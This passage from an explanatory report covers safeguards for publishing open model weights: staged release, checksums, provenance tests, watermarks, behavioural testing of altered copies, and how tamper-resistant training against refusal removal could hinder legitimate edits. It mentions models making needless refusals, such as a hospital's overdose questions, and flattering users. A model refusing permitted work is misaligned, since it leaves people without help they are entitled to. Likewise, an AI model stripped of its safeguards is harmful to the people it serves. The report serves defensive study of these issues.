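A publisher can release a model in stages, first to a few testers, then through a service it controls, and only later as a download. This gives it time to notice unexpected uses and fix problems before it publishes the weights, which it can't take back. Staging offers no protection after that, so it only helps if the publisher is prepared to postpone or cancel the last step.

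After release, a publisher can help users recognise altered copies by posting a checksum, a short code computed from the model file. Changing even one weight produces a different checksum. The publisher can add a digital signature so that anyone can confirm who issued the checksum. If someone passes off an edited model as the original, users can detect this by comparing its checksum with the published one.

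A checksum mismatch doesn't show what changed. Many people download compressed copies instead of the original, and these always fail the check because quantisation rewrites the weights. Someone who makes a compressed copy could state the original's checksum and the exact conversion used, so that others could repeat the conversion and compare the results. None of this affects people who knowingly choose an edited model.

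Other methods are meant to identify where a model came from even after someone has changed it. Statistical tests can determine with little computation whether two models were trained independently, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Developers can also build a watermark into the weights, but fine-tuning, merging or quantisation can make it undetectable.

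To check for changes in behaviour, a tester could give the original and the copy the same prompts and compare how often they refuse, how long their answers are and how readily they agree with a user's mistakes. Small changes take many prompts to detect. If 10% of the original's answers are flattering and 15% of the copy's are, a standard test needs about 700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison will also miss any change the tester did not think to measure.

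The tester should use the exact file and software that users will run. In one of Proud and Fram's experiments, saving eight fine-tuned models in a 16-bit format rounded away 37–41% of the intended weight changes, yet the number of harmful requests they complied with changed by at most eight out of 200. In other experiments, the same kind of rounding removed most of a gentle update's effect. How much the weights change is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour changes, as was also the case after further training.

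Few publishers have reported using any of these measures. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned filtering training data for safety, and only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of a tampered version. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods of tracing copies, although some publishers may have used them without reporting it.

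### Would harder-to-edit weights block useful edits?

None of these studies measured whether a defended model can still be edited for harmless purposes, so we can only infer this from how the defences work. ReFAT changes how a model responds when it loses the refusal direction, so there is no obvious reason why amplifying a direction for gloom or brevity would stop working.

These defences are more likely to interfere with edits that correct mistaken refusals. Wang and colleagues' method needs to find a direction for mistaken refusals that it can separate from warranted ones. If training spreads refusal over many directions and ties it to other abilities, the two may be harder to separate, and correcting one needless refusal could remove some of the model's general knowledge. Proud and Fram suggest deliberately binding refusal to the computations a model needs for its tasks, so that anyone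 who removes it also damages the model. A hospital trying to stop a model from refusing questions about overdoses could damage it in the same way.

Defences against fine-tuning could hinder a wider range of users, because adapting a model to new tasks is one of the main reasons for publishing its weights. Blocking all training would remove much of that benefit, and a defence that blocked only harmful training would have to distinguish it from legitimate training on similar material. Filtering avoids this problem because it leaves the model as easy to edit as before. However, people who need the missing knowledge, such as vaccine researchers, would have to supply it themselves or use another model.
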